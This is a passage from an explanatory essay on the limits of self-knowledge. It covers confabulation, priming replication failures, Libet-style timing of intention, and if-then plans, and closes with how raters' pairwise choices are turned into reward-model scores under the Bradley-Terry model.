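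The argument works only if the same process produces both accurate and mistaken explanations. Otherwise, people might introspect their reasons when they can and guess when they can't, without noticing the change. Similarly, a false memory can seem real, but most people still remember what they had for breakfast.

Carruthers argues for the missing premise, that people use one process throughout. He thinks this is the simpler theory, and that people who sometimes introspect and sometimes guess ought to be able to tell which they are doing. He also argues that people's mistakes about themselves are the ones they would make if they were interpreting. The women who judged the job applicant, for example, made much the same mistakes as the observers, so the premise is fairly plausible for those judgements.

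This explanation is less plausible for the people who chose between a hundred pairs of homes. They did better than their observers, so they must have had some information that the observers lacked. That information may have come from a remembered plan, from inner speech that they interpreted, or from introspection of the decision itself. The argument from confabulation rests on an assumption about which of these it was.

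Even if the argument worked for causes, it would extend to present thoughts and feelings only if people confabulated those too. Carruthers gives so much weight to the students who were paid a dollar because they seem to have been mistaken about how much they had enjoyed the task, and not only about why.

If a false reason seems just like a true one to the person who gives it, her certainty about why she acted is poor evidence that she is correct. She may well be right, but she would have to find that out another way, such as by checking whether she chooses differently when the supposed reason is absent.

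## How strongly do unnoticed influences change judgement?

Researchers can also find influences that people never mention by checking whether a choice changes when a supposed reason is absent. In some of these experiments, people don't notice the stimulus because it is too faint or brief. In others, they notice the stimulus but not its effect, as with the heating in the flat.

Invisible stimuli have a more sinister reputation than visible ones, but there is weaker evidence that they influence people. In a famous story, a cinema flashed pictures of Pepsi or popcorn during a film, and the audience rushed to the counter. According to Bargh, Chen and Burrows, this "did not and does not work", even though their own 1996 article persuaded many psychologists that unnoticed influences direct much of what people do.

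In one of their own experiments, a computer flashed a young man's face for at most 26 milliseconds before each round of a tedious task, then appeared to lose the student's work. The 41 students, none of whom was African American, reacted with more hostility if the faces had been African American than if they had been white (2.79 against 2.13 on scales that ran to 10). Only two students reported seeing any faces.

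Later researchers have had trouble repeating many such effects of invisible stimuli, according to Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), an essay on a blog about failed replications. The essay also reports that critics doubt whether participants were ever fully unaware. Someone who glimpses a face may say she saw nothing. Similarly, some people who denied seeing the red line in Nartker and colleagues' experiment could still say which side it had been on.

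Much stronger evidence shows that people fail to notice the effects of things they have plainly seen. But some of the best-known findings of this kind have turned out to be wrong, or at least the reported effects were far too large.

### Words about old age

Priming means exposing someone to a word or picture that brings related ideas to mind. Its simplest form is uncontroversial. People who have just read "nurse", for example, recognise the word "doctor" faster than people who have just read "cat". Behavioural priming is the bolder claim that such exposure also changes what people do.

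Bargh and colleagues gave students 30 scrambled sentences to unscramble, supposedly as a language test. For half of the students, the sentences contained words that Americans associate with old age, such as "Florida", "bingo" and "wrinkle", but none about slowness. As each student left, someone with a hidden stopwatch timed the first 9.75 metres of the walk to the lift. In the first experiment, with 30 students, those who had read the old-age words took an average of 8.28 seconds, compared with 7.30 for the others. In a repeat with 30 more students, the averages were 8.20 and 7.23 seconds.

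Psychologists often express such a difference as *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people within a group vary. When *d* is 1, the average person in the higher-scoring group scores higher than about 84 per cent of the other group. When *d* is 0.2, that person scores higher than about 58 per cent. The two walking experiments had effects of 1.04 and 0.79, which are very large for a few words in a language test.

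None of the walkers thought the words had affected them. In a separate check on 19 students, only one connected the words with old people. But Bargh and colleagues gave some of the 19 the version without old-age words, so fewer than 19 had anything to notice.

Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the experiment with 120 students in Brussels, using infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch. Students who had read the old-age words took 6.27 seconds and the others took 6.39, a difference that could easily be chance.

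They also tested awareness more carefully. Only four of the students who had read the old-age words said that the sentences were about old people. But when they had to choose between pictures of four kinds of people, the group as a whole picked the old person more often than chance would predict, so some had noticed more than they volunteered. Still, 96 per cent of all the students saw no link between the sentences and their walking.

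In a second experiment, Doyen and colleagues told five experimenters to expect slower walking from people who had read the old-age words, and five others to expect faster walking. The sensors recorded slower walking (6.95 seconds against 6.52) only when the experimenter expected it. Perhaps the experimenters spoke or moved more slowly and the students followed their example. The experiment had only 50 walkers, so its result deserves as much caution as the original. If the result is right, the experimenters' expectations slowed the students, rather than the words, and the students presumably didn't notice that influence either.

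Doyen and colleagues suspected that the same thing had happened in New York, where they thought nobody had taken precautions against it. But according to the 1996 article, the experimenter picked ready-made packets at random so that he wouldn't know which words a student had received. He did return to the room when the student had finished, though, and Doyen's team found that a glance at the sheet was enough to identify which words the student had received.

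John Bargh replied that one failure could not outweigh many published successes. Replication Index points out that some of those studies had failed to repeat his result. In a 1998 article, for example, Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues found that old-age words slowed people by only 0.25 and 0.29 standard deviations, and neither result was statistically significant. The article's main finding was instead that people walked faster when they had also thought about one particular old person, the Dutch Queen Mother.

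Replication Index combined 15 tests of old-age words published up to 2012 and adjusted for journals' preference for positive results. The estimated effect was 0.42, with a margin of error from −0.01 to 0.71. If the true effect were 0.42, an experiment on 30 people would detect it only about one time in five, so Bargh would have needed luck to find it twice. The adjustment is rough with so few studies, and it cannot include unpublished failures.

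### Who finds priming effects?

Reviews of the wider literature on behavioural priming disagree. In *On Priming Action*, Weingarten, Chen and colleagues averaged 133 studies that used words as primes and found an effect of about 0.33 to 0.35. In *Priming Behavior*, Dai and colleagues (2023) also found a moderate effect across a wider range of primes. But an average of published studies can be badly wrong if researchers mostly publish the experiments that work. According to Replication Index, the average effect was 0.02 in the preregistered studies in the 2023 review, where researchers had committed to a plan before collecting data.

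Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, avoided much of this problem by looking only at attempts to repeat an earlier experiment as exactly as possible. They found 70. When the team included an author of the original experiment, 12 of 18 succeeded, with an average effect of 0.40. None of the other 52 succeeded, and their average effect was 0.002.

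Defenders of priming can say that it depends on delicate details that only the original researchers know how to get right. Critics suspect that researchers with a stake in a result are more likely to analyse their data in ways that favour it, even without meaning to cheat. Mac Giolla and colleagues cannot show which explanation is correct, but either one weakens the original claim. If independent researchers cannot produce an effect by deliberately copying the procedure, there is little reason to think that stray words and pictures routinely produce it in daily life.

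### Numbers, wording and order

In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein, Ratliff and colleagues in the Many Labs project gave the same short set of experiments to 6,344 people in 36 groups, in laboratories and online. The set tested priming alongside older findings, which made the contrast between them unusually clear.

One experiment studied anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. Participants saw a figure that was clearly too high or too low, then estimated a quantity such as the height of Mount Everest or the population of Chicago.

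Another was about framing, in which the wording of a choice changes while the options stay the same. In the scenario, a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme will certainly save 200 of them, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people tend to prefer the certain programme. When the same programme is described as one in which 400 people will certainly die, more people choose the gamble.

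The project also tested two kinds of priming. In one, people guessed the time of day in photographs and then answered questions about politics. For half of the participants, two of the photographs included an American flag. In the other, a faint picture of banknotes appeared behind a questionnaire, and people then said how fair they thought their society was.

| What varied | People | Original effect (*d*) | Effect in Many Labs (*d*) |
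|---|---|---|---|
| High or low number before an estimate (four questions) | 5,284 to 5,627 | 0.93 | 1.17 to 2.42 |
| Lives saved or lives lost | 6,271 | 1.13 | 0.60 |
| Answer options for hours of television | 5,899 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Order of two questions about foreign reporters | 6,276 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| American flag in photographs | 4,896 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Banknotes behind the page | 6,333 | 0.80 | −0.02 |

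The surviving effects are large enough to matter. In the disease problem, an effect of 0.60 means that the share of people who gamble shifts by at most about 29 percentage points. Question order shifts answers by at most about 15 points: more people agreed to let North Korean reporters into their country if they had first answered whether North Korea should let in reporters from theirs. Wording can even reverse which of two options people prefer, which is a problem for anyone who treats their answers as a record of fixed preferences.

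Klein and colleagues also found little support for the idea that priming works only in the right setting. The flag results varied between groups no more than chance would predict, but they should have varied more if flags had influenced people in some places and not in others. The size of an effect depended far more on which effect was being tested than on who took part or where.

Psychology findings outside priming have also failed to replicate. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) retested 28 findings from across psychology with 15,305 people, and only 15 of the findings replicated.

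Nobody knows exactly why the anchoring effects replicated and the flag effect did not. One plausible reason is that a number helps to answer a question about a number, whereas a flag in a photograph has no bearing on gun control. But then anchoring may not be an *unnoticed* influence, because someone who has no idea how many people live in Chicago might knowingly treat the number as a hint. The Many Labs experiments measured how much numbers and wording influenced people, but not whether people noticed the influence.

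### Choosing a car while solving anagrams

Another line of research credits the unconscious with good judgement. In 2006 Dijksterhuis and colleagues claimed that people make complicated choices better if they stop thinking about them. They argued that conscious thought can handle only a few facts at a time, whereas unconscious thought can weigh a large number. In a typical experiment:

1. People read ten or more facts about each of four cars, one fact at a time and in jumbled order.
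2. Some then think carefully about the cars for a few minutes. Others solve anagrams, which keeps them from thinking about the cars.
3. Everyone chooses a car. The researchers have already decided that the best one is the car with the most good features.

In the 2006 report, 60 per cent of the distracted people chose the best of the four cars, compared with 25 per cent of those who had thought about it. Picking a car at random would also have a 25 per cent chance of success.

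That is a reason to suspect the task made careful thinking difficult. In their 2014 critical review, *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks argue that such experiments need a third group who choose immediately. If distracted people choose better than those who think carefully, but no better than those who choose immediately, then careful thinking made the choices worse and unconscious thought did not improve them. Few experiments have found that distracted people choose better than both other groups.

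Careful thinkers may do badly because they have to work from jumbled, half-remembered facts for longer than they would like. John Payne and colleagues found that people who could think for as long as they wanted made choices as good as those of distracted people. The distracted people may also have made up their minds while reading about the cars, as 60 per cent of participants did in one study. The 2006 study also defined the best car oddly, counting cup holders as heavily as fuel economy.

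The best evidence for unconscious thought comes from Marius Usher and colleagues, who tailored the options to what each participant had said mattered to them. Almost 70 per cent of distracted people chose their best option, compared with fewer than 30 per cent of those who thought carefully. But no group chose immediately, so the experiment cannot show that anything useful happened during the distraction.

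Attempts to repeat the original finding have mostly been unsuccessful. Acker, in *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making*, did not find the effect in a test of 98 students, then combined 17 experiments and found little evidence that unconscious thought has an advantage. The largest effects came from the smallest samples, as one would expect if small experiments were published mainly when they found an effect. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012), in *The unconscious thought advantage*, looked for conditions that would produce the advantage and reported more failures.

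Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, then tested the claim that distraction leads to better decisions than careful thought. They combined the published studies and ran a large experiment of their own, which Scientific American reported was designed to give the effect the best possible chance of appearing. They concluded that the claim has no reliable support.

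Careful thought doesn't always help, though. Across 16 experiments from their own laboratories, Newell and Tim Rakow found strong evidence that the two ways of choosing worked equally well. Whether thinking helps may depend on how much a person knows. When doctors used a structured method to think through complex cases, experts made 50 per cent more correct diagnoses than when they answered immediately, while novices did worse.

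### A fair test of awareness

Even when an influence is real, researchers need a good test of what people know before they can call it unconscious. Newell and Shanks set out four criteria for such a test:

- Reliable: the answers should not depend on things that leave the behaviour itself unaffected, such as a wish to look sensible.
- Relevant: the questions should be about the information that people actually used.
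- Immediate: researchers should ask during the task, if that doesn't disturb it, or as soon as possible afterwards.
- Sensitive: people should have good conditions for remembering, such as the same cues they had when they decided.

They apply these criteria to a well-known gambling experiment that Antoine Bechara and colleagues reported in 1997. People drew 100 cards from four decks. Two decks paid $100 a card, but their penalties were so large that players lost money on them in the long run. The other two paid $50 a card, and players made money on them. After 20 cards, and then after every 10, the researchers asked people to say all they knew about the game and how they felt about it. Bechara and colleagues concluded that people began choosing from the good decks before they knew which ones were good.

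The questions were reasonably immediate but not very sensitive, because someone who suspects that the third deck is better might not think this worth mentioning when asked about the game in general. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) therefore asked people to rate each deck, estimate what they would win from it, and say which they would choose if they could use only one. Maia and McClelland also judged each deck by the wins and losses that a person had seen so far, since a deck that will lose money later may have been a sensible choice up to then.

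After 20 cards, 85 per cent of people named a good deck as the one they would keep. With the original method, nobody had shown such knowledge before card 30. People's answers followed the payoffs more closely than their choices did. The evidence for an early preference for good decks was also weak, because the preference was not statistically significant in the 1997 study and two later studies failed to find it.

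The detailed questions may have created the knowledge they were supposed to measure, since a person who has to rate four decks will start comparing them. Even if they did, that would not support the original claim, which also depends on people choosing well before they know anything.

Better questions can also reveal self-knowledge in people who seemed to lack it. In a study by Clare Harries and colleagues, family doctors decided whether to prescribe drugs to each of 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, they saw 12 charts of how different doctors had weighed the patients' features and picked the three that looked most like their own way of deciding. Almost half included their own chart, compared with the quarter expected from guessing.

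Newell and Shanks are less convincing about the stocking study. They argue that the question about position was irrelevant, because position affected only the order in which shoppers compared the pairs. In their view, calling a shopper unconsciously influenced by position would be like saying that a woman who rents the flat she saw on Thursday was unconsciously influenced by the day of the week. But if seeing the flats in another order would have led her to rent a different one, she would surely want to know that, and she leaves it out when she explains her choice by the flat's quality.

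Newell and Shanks conclude that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions in the areas they reviewed. Several published replies accept part of this. *Is the unconscious, if it exists, a superior decision maker?* (2014) adds that there is no convincing evidence that supposedly unconscious processes are superior either. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014), in *Why decision making may not require awareness*, agree about the "intelligent" unconscious, but warn against concluding that unconscious influences don't exist. Ogilvie and Carruthers (2014), in *Better tests of consciousness are needed*, welcome some of the advice about method while calling general scepticism about unconscious processes unwarranted. (This is the same Carruthers who thinks that people have to interpret their own thoughts.)

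The replies are right that a poor test of awareness doesn't show that people were aware. Most of the studies that Newell and Shanks criticise don't settle whether they were. The criticism weakens the idea that the unconscious makes good decisions more than it weakens the claim that people often don't know how much a number or a choice of wording has influenced them.

### Looking for bias in one's own thoughts

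If people could notice an anchor influencing their estimate, a warning should help them resist it. Timothy Wilson and colleagues reported in 1996 that people they had warned about anchoring still moved their estimates towards an arbitrary number in front of them. These people may not have noticed the influence, or they may have noticed it and corrected too little.

People also tend to think that such biases affect others more than themselves. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named this the bias blind spot in 2002, after finding that people rated themselves as less prone to a range of biases than the average American. Pronin's explanation is that people judge others by what they do, but judge themselves by searching their own thoughts. A recruiter who wonders whether an applicant's photograph swayed her will remember thinking about his qualifications but not his looks, and conclude that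 she was fair. But if the photograph made his qualifications seem more impressive, she would remember the same thoughts. Someone who had relied too heavily on a machine's advice would find the same reassurance in searching their thoughts.

Some attitudes that psychologists assumed were hidden turn out to be easier to find. The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into paired categories. Someone who sorts faster when "good" shares a key with one social group than with another is supposed to have a more favourable automatic reaction to the first group. People's scores often match their stated attitudes only loosely. In the Many Labs data, for example, Klein and colleagues found a correlation of 0.38 between people's test scores for attitudes to mathematics and the attitudes they reported. Many researchers took such gaps to mean that the attitudes were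 unconscious.

Adam Hahn and colleagues (2014) asked people to predict their scores for five social groups before taking the test. The predictions were surprisingly accurate, and better than people could have made from a general idea of how others respond. Someone may know that she reacts more warmly to one group but sincerely reject that reaction as a guide to what she thinks. If researchers ask only about her opinions, they will miss a reaction she could have reported, a mistake the relevance criterion is meant to prevent.

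An automatic reaction is a product in Nisbett and Wilson's sense, so even they might expect people to know about it. But people may not know whether the reaction affected a particular decision. The recruiter might correctly predict that the test will show a preference for younger people, and still be unable to tell whether that preference made the older applicant's answers seem vague to her.

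## Does conscious intention come too late to cause action?

A recruiter presumably knows when she decides to click "reject", even if she doesn't know whether the applicant's age affected her verdict. An experiment by Benjamin Libet seemed to show that even a simple decision like this begins in the brain before the person is conscious of making it. Many people took the result as evidence for inertness, the claim that conscious thought plays no part in causing action.

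### Timing the urge to move

Researchers had known since 1965 that a slow build-up of electrical activity in the brain, called the readiness potential, begins up to a second or more before people move of their own accord. Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, asked whether people become conscious of wanting to move equally early. They tested five students as follows:

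1. The student watches a spot of light circle a screen like the second hand of a clock, but going round once every 2.56 seconds.
2. After one full turn, she flexes her fingers or wrist whenever she feels like it. She tries to let the urge come by itself, without planning.
3. Electrodes on her scalp record her brain activity, and electrodes on her forearm record the moment the muscle becomes active.
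4. She reports where the spot was when she first became aware of wanting to move.
5. She does this 40 times. The researchers line up the 40 brain recordings by the moment of movement and average them, because the readiness potential is too faint to measure reliably in a single recording.

In 20 sets of movements that the students described as entirely spontaneous, the readiness potential began an average of 535 milliseconds before the muscle became active. The students reported wanting to move 192 milliseconds before the muscle became active, about a third of a second after the readiness potential began. This delay between the readiness potential and the reported wish to move was about 800 milliseconds in sets that included some planned movements, but only 87 milliseconds in five other spontaneous sets.

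The students' reports were not perfectly accurate. When they used the clock to time a faint pulse on the hand, they placed it 47 milliseconds too early on average. They also reported moving 86 milliseconds before their muscles became active. A 2022 study, *Manipulations of Libet clock parameters affect intention timing awareness*, found that the clock's settings affect when people report intending to move. Researchers can check the reported time of a pulse, but not of an urge. Still, an error of 50 milliseconds would not account for the 350-millisecond gap.

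### From timing to causes

Libet (1999) later explained that if conscious will commands the brain to act, it should appear before the readiness potential or just as it starts. The argument that the brain decides first needs several premises:

- People's reports of when they intended to move are roughly accurate.
- The readiness potential begins before the conscious intention.
- The start of the readiness potential is the brain's decision to move.
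- A cause cannot come after its effect.

If all four are true, the conscious intention did not cause the decision. To extend this to human action in general, one must also assume that other actions begin the same way as flexing a finger. Haggard and Libet drew the strongest conclusion, that if the intention comes after the start of the readiness potential, "conscious free will cannot exist".

Even if every premise is true, the intention could still help to cause the movement, just as a domino knocked over by one domino can knock over another. The students reported feeling the urge about 200 milliseconds before they moved, which is early enough to affect the movement. At most, the argument shows that the conscious intention didn't start the process.

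The 1983 paper's conclusions were more cautious than many later accounts of them. Libet and his colleagues thought a person could still consciously veto a movement in the last 150 to 200 milliseconds before it, and some students reported suppressing urges to move. They also wrote that their evidence didn't exclude conscious control of actions that people deliberate about first. The veto may also begin unconsciously, since Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013), in *There Is No Free Won't*, found brain activity that predicted people's decisions to hold back. The same reply about dominoes can be made to that finding.

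The students had also consciously agreed to flex their fingers before the clock started. *The performance of mind*, published in 2026, argues that the decision to move was therefore conscious all along, and only their awareness of its exact timing came late. This seems right, because a student who mistakenly thought she was supposed to sit still would have done so.

### Predicting left or right

Some critics objected that a gap of a few hundred milliseconds could come from errors in reading the clock. Others pointed out that the readiness potential might reflect general preparation rather than a particular choice. In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Chun Siong Soon, Marcel Brass and colleagues tried to answer both objections by scanning people's brains while they chose between two buttons. People watched a screen showing a letter that changed every half-second.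 They pressed the left or right button when they felt the urge, then reported which letter had been showing when they decided. In almost nine out of ten trials, they reported deciding within the last second before the press.

The researchers trained a computer program to recognise patterns of brain activity that tended to come before each choice, and tested it on choices it had not seen. Patterns near the front of the brain predicted the choice up to seven seconds before people said they had made it. The lead may have been ten seconds, because brain activity takes time to show up in a scan.

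However, *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, a 2013 review, puts the accuracy of these predictions at only 55 to 60 per cent, when guessing would give 50 per cent. The brain may have already decided, and the scanner may have detected that decision imprecisely. Or the activity may have made one button slightly more likely without settling the choice. Similarly, a salty lunch makes a person more likely to order a large drink later, even though she hasn't yet decided to.

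In 2012, Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska showed that a program could predict which button a person would press about as well from their earlier presses as from a brain scan. The scanner might therefore have been picking up traces of earlier choices. Soon, Allefeld and colleagues disputed this in *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices* (2014). Even if they are right, a signal whose predictions are wrong at least 40 per cent of the time is weak evidence that the decision has already been made. In a press release published by the news service idw, the 2008 research team said they did not know where the final decision is made or whether the person could still reverse it.

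### How a rising curve can appear without a decision

The most important challenge to Libet concerns the premise that the readiness potential starts when the brain decides. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012) argue in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* that the build-up could come largely from random fluctuations and the way researchers average them.

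Suppose a computer tosses a fair coin repeatedly, adding a point for heads and subtracting one for tails, and rings a bell when the score first reaches 10. The score must have been 9 one toss before the bell and 8 two tosses before. Three tosses before, it was 7 or 9, and further back it could have had many values. If someone lines up a thousand runs by the moment of the bell and averages them, the average climbs smoothly to 10. Nothing started pushing the score up at the foot of that curve, though the curve can give that impression. The score had often climbed to 8 and fallen back, but those climbs are missing from the end of the curve because no bell came right after them.

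Schurger and colleagues' model adds a steady push, which represents the person's general intention to move at some point soon, and a leak, which drains activity away. In each short step of time:

change in activity = (push − leak × current activity) × length of step + random noise

For example, if the push is 0.11 and the leak is 0.5, activity settles around 0.22, where the two cancel out. If the person moves when activity reaches 0.3, the push alone will never get it there. Exactly when she moves depends on when a random fluctuation carries activity over the threshold.

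The researchers chose the model's settings to match how long people waited before moving in Libet's task. With the same settings, the model also reproduced the shape of the early readiness potential almost perfectly. This match is stronger evidence for the model because they hadn't adjusted it to fit the curve.

They also tested a new prediction. In some trials, a click at an unpredictable moment told people to press the button at once. If activity is always drifting up and down, people should respond faster when it happens to be near the threshold already. Recordings from before the click did show a build-up ahead of the fastest third of responses, compared with the slowest third. People could not have been preparing to respond to a click that they couldn't predict. (The researchers left out the few trials in which people said they had been about to move anyway.)

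Libet and his colleagues had considered a similar idea in 1983 and rejected it because they thought something would still have to start biasing the fluctuations when the readiness potential began. The coin game shows that this is wrong, since the average curve starts to rise without any change in the coin.

If Schurger and colleagues are right, the decision to move *now* happens when activity crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the movement. Their participants reported the urge to move 152 milliseconds before it. The gap between decision and urge that made Libet's result startling would then disappear.

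They acknowledge that their experiment shows only that the readiness potential could reflect random fluctuations, not that it does. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, found that brain activity became less variable from trial to trial before people acted on their own initiative than before they acted on instruction. The model could reproduce this only with the extra assumption that the noise decreases before the action, which suggests some consistent preparation. *Free Will and Neuroscience*, a 2016 review, points out that even on Schurger's account the readiness potential comes before awareness and helps to predict the action. So something unconscious does seem to influence exactly when people move, though that is much less than deciding that they will move.

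Recent work has made the original interpretation look even weaker. According to *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* (2025), the electrical potential moves in the opposite direction to the familiar curve in about a third of individual trials, and the curve appears only in the average. In 2021, Moritz Braun, Janet Wessler and Malte Friese combined the results of experiments like Libet's and found broadly the same order of events. But only six studies had measured the gap between brain activity and conscious intention, and their combined estimate of its size was very uncertain.

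### Choices that matter

*Action fluency and conscious intention*, a 2026 paper, cites a proposal that voluntary actions tend to have four features: the person is conscious of acting, acts spontaneously, acts without an immediate outside trigger, and acts for a goal or reason. Libet's students had no reason to move at one moment rather than another, but people have reasons for most of the choices they care about.

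In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) showed 18 people pairs of charities and asked them to press a key for one of each pair. In some blocks of trials, the choice determined which charity could receive $1,000. In others, both charities would get $500 whatever the person pressed. When the choice mattered, people took more than twice as long (2.3 seconds against 1.0) and nearly always picked the charity they had rated higher beforehand. Their choices in the other blocks were close to random.

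The researchers found a clear readiness potential before the arbitrary choices but could not detect one before the choices that mattered. Schurger's model predicts this difference, because a person who prefers one charity doesn't need a random fluctuation to decide. When the researchers analysed the 18 participants individually, they found a significant build-up in 14 for arbitrary choices and in five for choices that mattered.

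The evidence that the readiness potential was absent is weaker than the evidence that it was smaller. The main analysis was inconclusive about its absence, and the data moderately favoured absence only when the researchers measured from a different starting point. Its absence also doesn't show that conscious reasoning made the choice, since the brain might weigh charities unconsciously somewhere the electrode didn't pick up. But the absence does remove the best reason for extending Libet's conclusion from finger movements to choosing a flat or rejecting an applicant.

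### The feeling of having willed something

In *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002), the psychologist Daniel Wegner argued that people infer that their intentions cause their actions, rather than observing it, much as they infer the reasons they give when they confabulate. On his theory, a person feels that she willed an action when a thought about it came just beforehand, the thought matched what happened, and no other cause was obvious.

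In a 1999 experiment, Wegner and Thalia Wheatley had a student and a partner rest their fingers on a small board that moved a cursor across a screen of little pictures. The student and partner stopped the cursor every half-minute or so, and the student rated how far she had intended each stop. The partner was secretly working with the experimenters and sometimes forced the cursor to stop on a particular picture, such as a swan. The student tended to rate a forced stop as more intended if she had heard the word "swan" through her headphones one or five seconds before it than if she had heard the word 30 seconds before or one second after.

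People can also make the opposite mistake and not realize that they are causing an action. In a practice called facilitated communication, helpers steadied the hands of people who could not speak so that those people could type, and many of them appeared to produce fluent messages. Controlled tests later showed that the helpers were writing the messages. Most of the helpers seem not to have known this.

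Wegner was probably right that the feeling of willing an action is fallible and depends partly on inference, but this doesn't show that intentions have no effect on what people do. A child with a toy steering wheel in the back of a car may feel that she is driving, but it doesn't follow that the driver's wheel is disconnected. The student with the cursor had not decided to stop on the swan, so her mistake can't show what happens when people do decide. Wegner separated the feeling of will from the question of whether conscious thoughts cause behaviour. He said scientists would have to answer that question by checking whether behaviour varies with those thoughts.

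### Plans that change what people do

Many experimenters have tested this with if-then plans, in which a person decides in advance when and where to act. An example is the woman's resolution on Thursday night: "If it's nine o'clock tomorrow, I'll ring the agent."

In a 2002 study by Sarah Milne, Sheina Orbell and Paschal Sheeran, some students read material about exercise and heart disease, and some of these also wrote down when and where they would exercise in the following week. Of the students who made a plan, 91 per cent reported exercising, compared with 35 per cent of those who only read the material and 38 per cent of those who did neither. The reading made students keener to exercise, but only those who also made a plan reported exercising more.

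Peter Gollwitzer and Sheeran combined 94 tests of such plans in 2006 and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations, so the average person with a plan did better than about 74 per cent of people without one. In 2024, Sheeran and colleagues reviewed 642 tests and reported effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the outcome.

These averages may be too high, for the same reasons that the averages for priming were. Many of the studies were small, and many relied on what people said they had done. Field trials with independent records have found smaller effects. Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2011) sent employees reminders about free flu vaccinations. Of those who received only the reminder, 33 per cent got vaccinated, and adding a prompt to write down a date and time raised this by about four percentage points. Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2018) asked gym members to plan their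 visits for two weeks and found no benefit. So plans work only in some situations, and probably less well than the early studies suggested. But some large independent trials have still found an effect, unlike those that tested whether words about old age change walking speed.

Gollwitzer thinks that a plan works by linking an action to a cue, so that the person acts almost automatically when the cue appears. If he is right, a conscious thought can cause an action even when the person makes no new decision at the moment of acting. In that case, an experimenter who timed the woman's urge to pick up the phone at nine would miss the thought that led her to do it, which she had the night before.

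Roy Baumeister, E. J. Masicampo and Kathleen Vohs reviewed a much wider range of experiments in *Do Conscious Thoughts Cause Behavior?* (2011). They considered only studies that randomly assigned people to think in different ways and then measured what they did. For example, mentally rehearsing a skill improves performance, and students who pictured themselves studying for an exam did better than students who pictured themselves getting a good mark. They report strong evidence that conscious thought causes behaviour, though often indirectly, after a delay, and in combination with unconscious processes. Some of the studies come from the same period and the same kind of laboratory as the priming experiments that failed to replicate, so the individual findings need checking, but the general conclusion doesn't depend on any one of them.

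### Is it consciousness that does the work?

Someone who thinks conscious intentions don't cause actions can accept all of this evidence and still compare the experience of planning to the dial on the boiler, since asking a person to make a plan also changes her brain. No experiment can rule this out, because nobody knows how to change a person's conscious thoughts while leaving her brain exactly as it was.

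Experiments can test whether people do as well when they process the same information without being aware of it. In a 1994 study, James Debner and Larry Jacoby flashed a word such as "table", then showed people its first three letters and asked them to complete it as any word *except* the one they had just seen. People avoided the word if they had seen it clearly, but if it had flashed by too quickly for that, they used it more often than if it had never appeared. The word evidently affected them either way, but they could follow the instruction only when they knew what the word was.

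This is good evidence that conscious and unconscious information have different effects. But it doesn't isolate consciousness, because a word shown for longer also produces a stronger response in the brain, and that stronger response might explain the different effects.

The trials of plans show that getting people to think differently can, at least sometimes, change what they do. If a manager wants a recruiter to write down her own verdict before looking at the software's ranking, the manager can test whether asking the recruiter to plan this works, without knowing whether the experience of planning has any effect by itself.

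## Do the comparisons used to train AI models record real preferences?

A company that trains an AI model on raters' choices needs those choices to reflect real preferences, though it too can ignore whether conscious thought caused them. When a rater picks the sympathetic answer for the nervous presenter, the company treats her choice as a record of a preference she would report again tomorrow. But she may have formed that preference only when she saw the two answers, or she may have had no preference even as she clicked.

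### From choices to scores

Developers usually turn labels into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Each answer has a score, and the chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

This is called the logistic function. If the scores are equal, the chance that a person chooses A is 50 per cent. If A is ahead by 1, it is 73 per cent, and if A is ahead by 2, it is 88 per cent. The formula also works backwards. If 80 per cent of people choose A, the odds are 4 to 1, and the gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39, which statisticians call the log-odds.

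A reward model produces such scores from the text of the answers. For each pair in the training data, its scores imply some chance that the rater would choose as she did, and the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that chance. A chance of 80 per cent gives a penalty of 0.22, and a chance of 20 per cent gives 1.61. Training adjusts the model to minimise the total penalty.

Now suppose that 80 per cent of raters prefer A, but one label in five is reversed at random because people misread an answer or press the wrong button. A then receives 68 per cent of the labels, with 64 per cent from people who prefer A and recorded it correctly (0.8 × 0.8) and 4 per cent from people who prefer B and recorded it wrongly (0.2 × 0.2). The log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0.75, so the gap shrinks by almost half, but A still ranks above B. Random flips can't reverse the ranking unless they affect more than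 half of the labels.

Random errors make the ranking harder to find. If 80 per cent of labels favour answer A, a majority of five raters will choose it 94 per cent of the time. If only 68 per cent do, that falls to 81 per cent. A company can fix this by collecting more labels, but that would not help if the errors consistently favoured one kind of answer, such as longer or more flattering ones.

The Bradley-Terry model also gives the same result for very different situations. If half of the labels favour each answer, it gives the two answers equal scores, whether half of the raters strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, everyone thinks the answers are about equally good, or nobody cares and they all clicked at random.

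### Preferences that depend on the question

A constructed preference is one a person assembles while answering, so it can depend on how someone asks the question. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported a famous example in 1971, the preference reversal, in which people choose A over B when comparing them directly but give B the higher number when valuing each separately. For example, someone might choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over a bet with a small chance of a large one, then put a higher price on the second bet. Her answers need not be random, because choosing may draw her attention to the chance of winning, and naming a price may draw it to the size of the prize.

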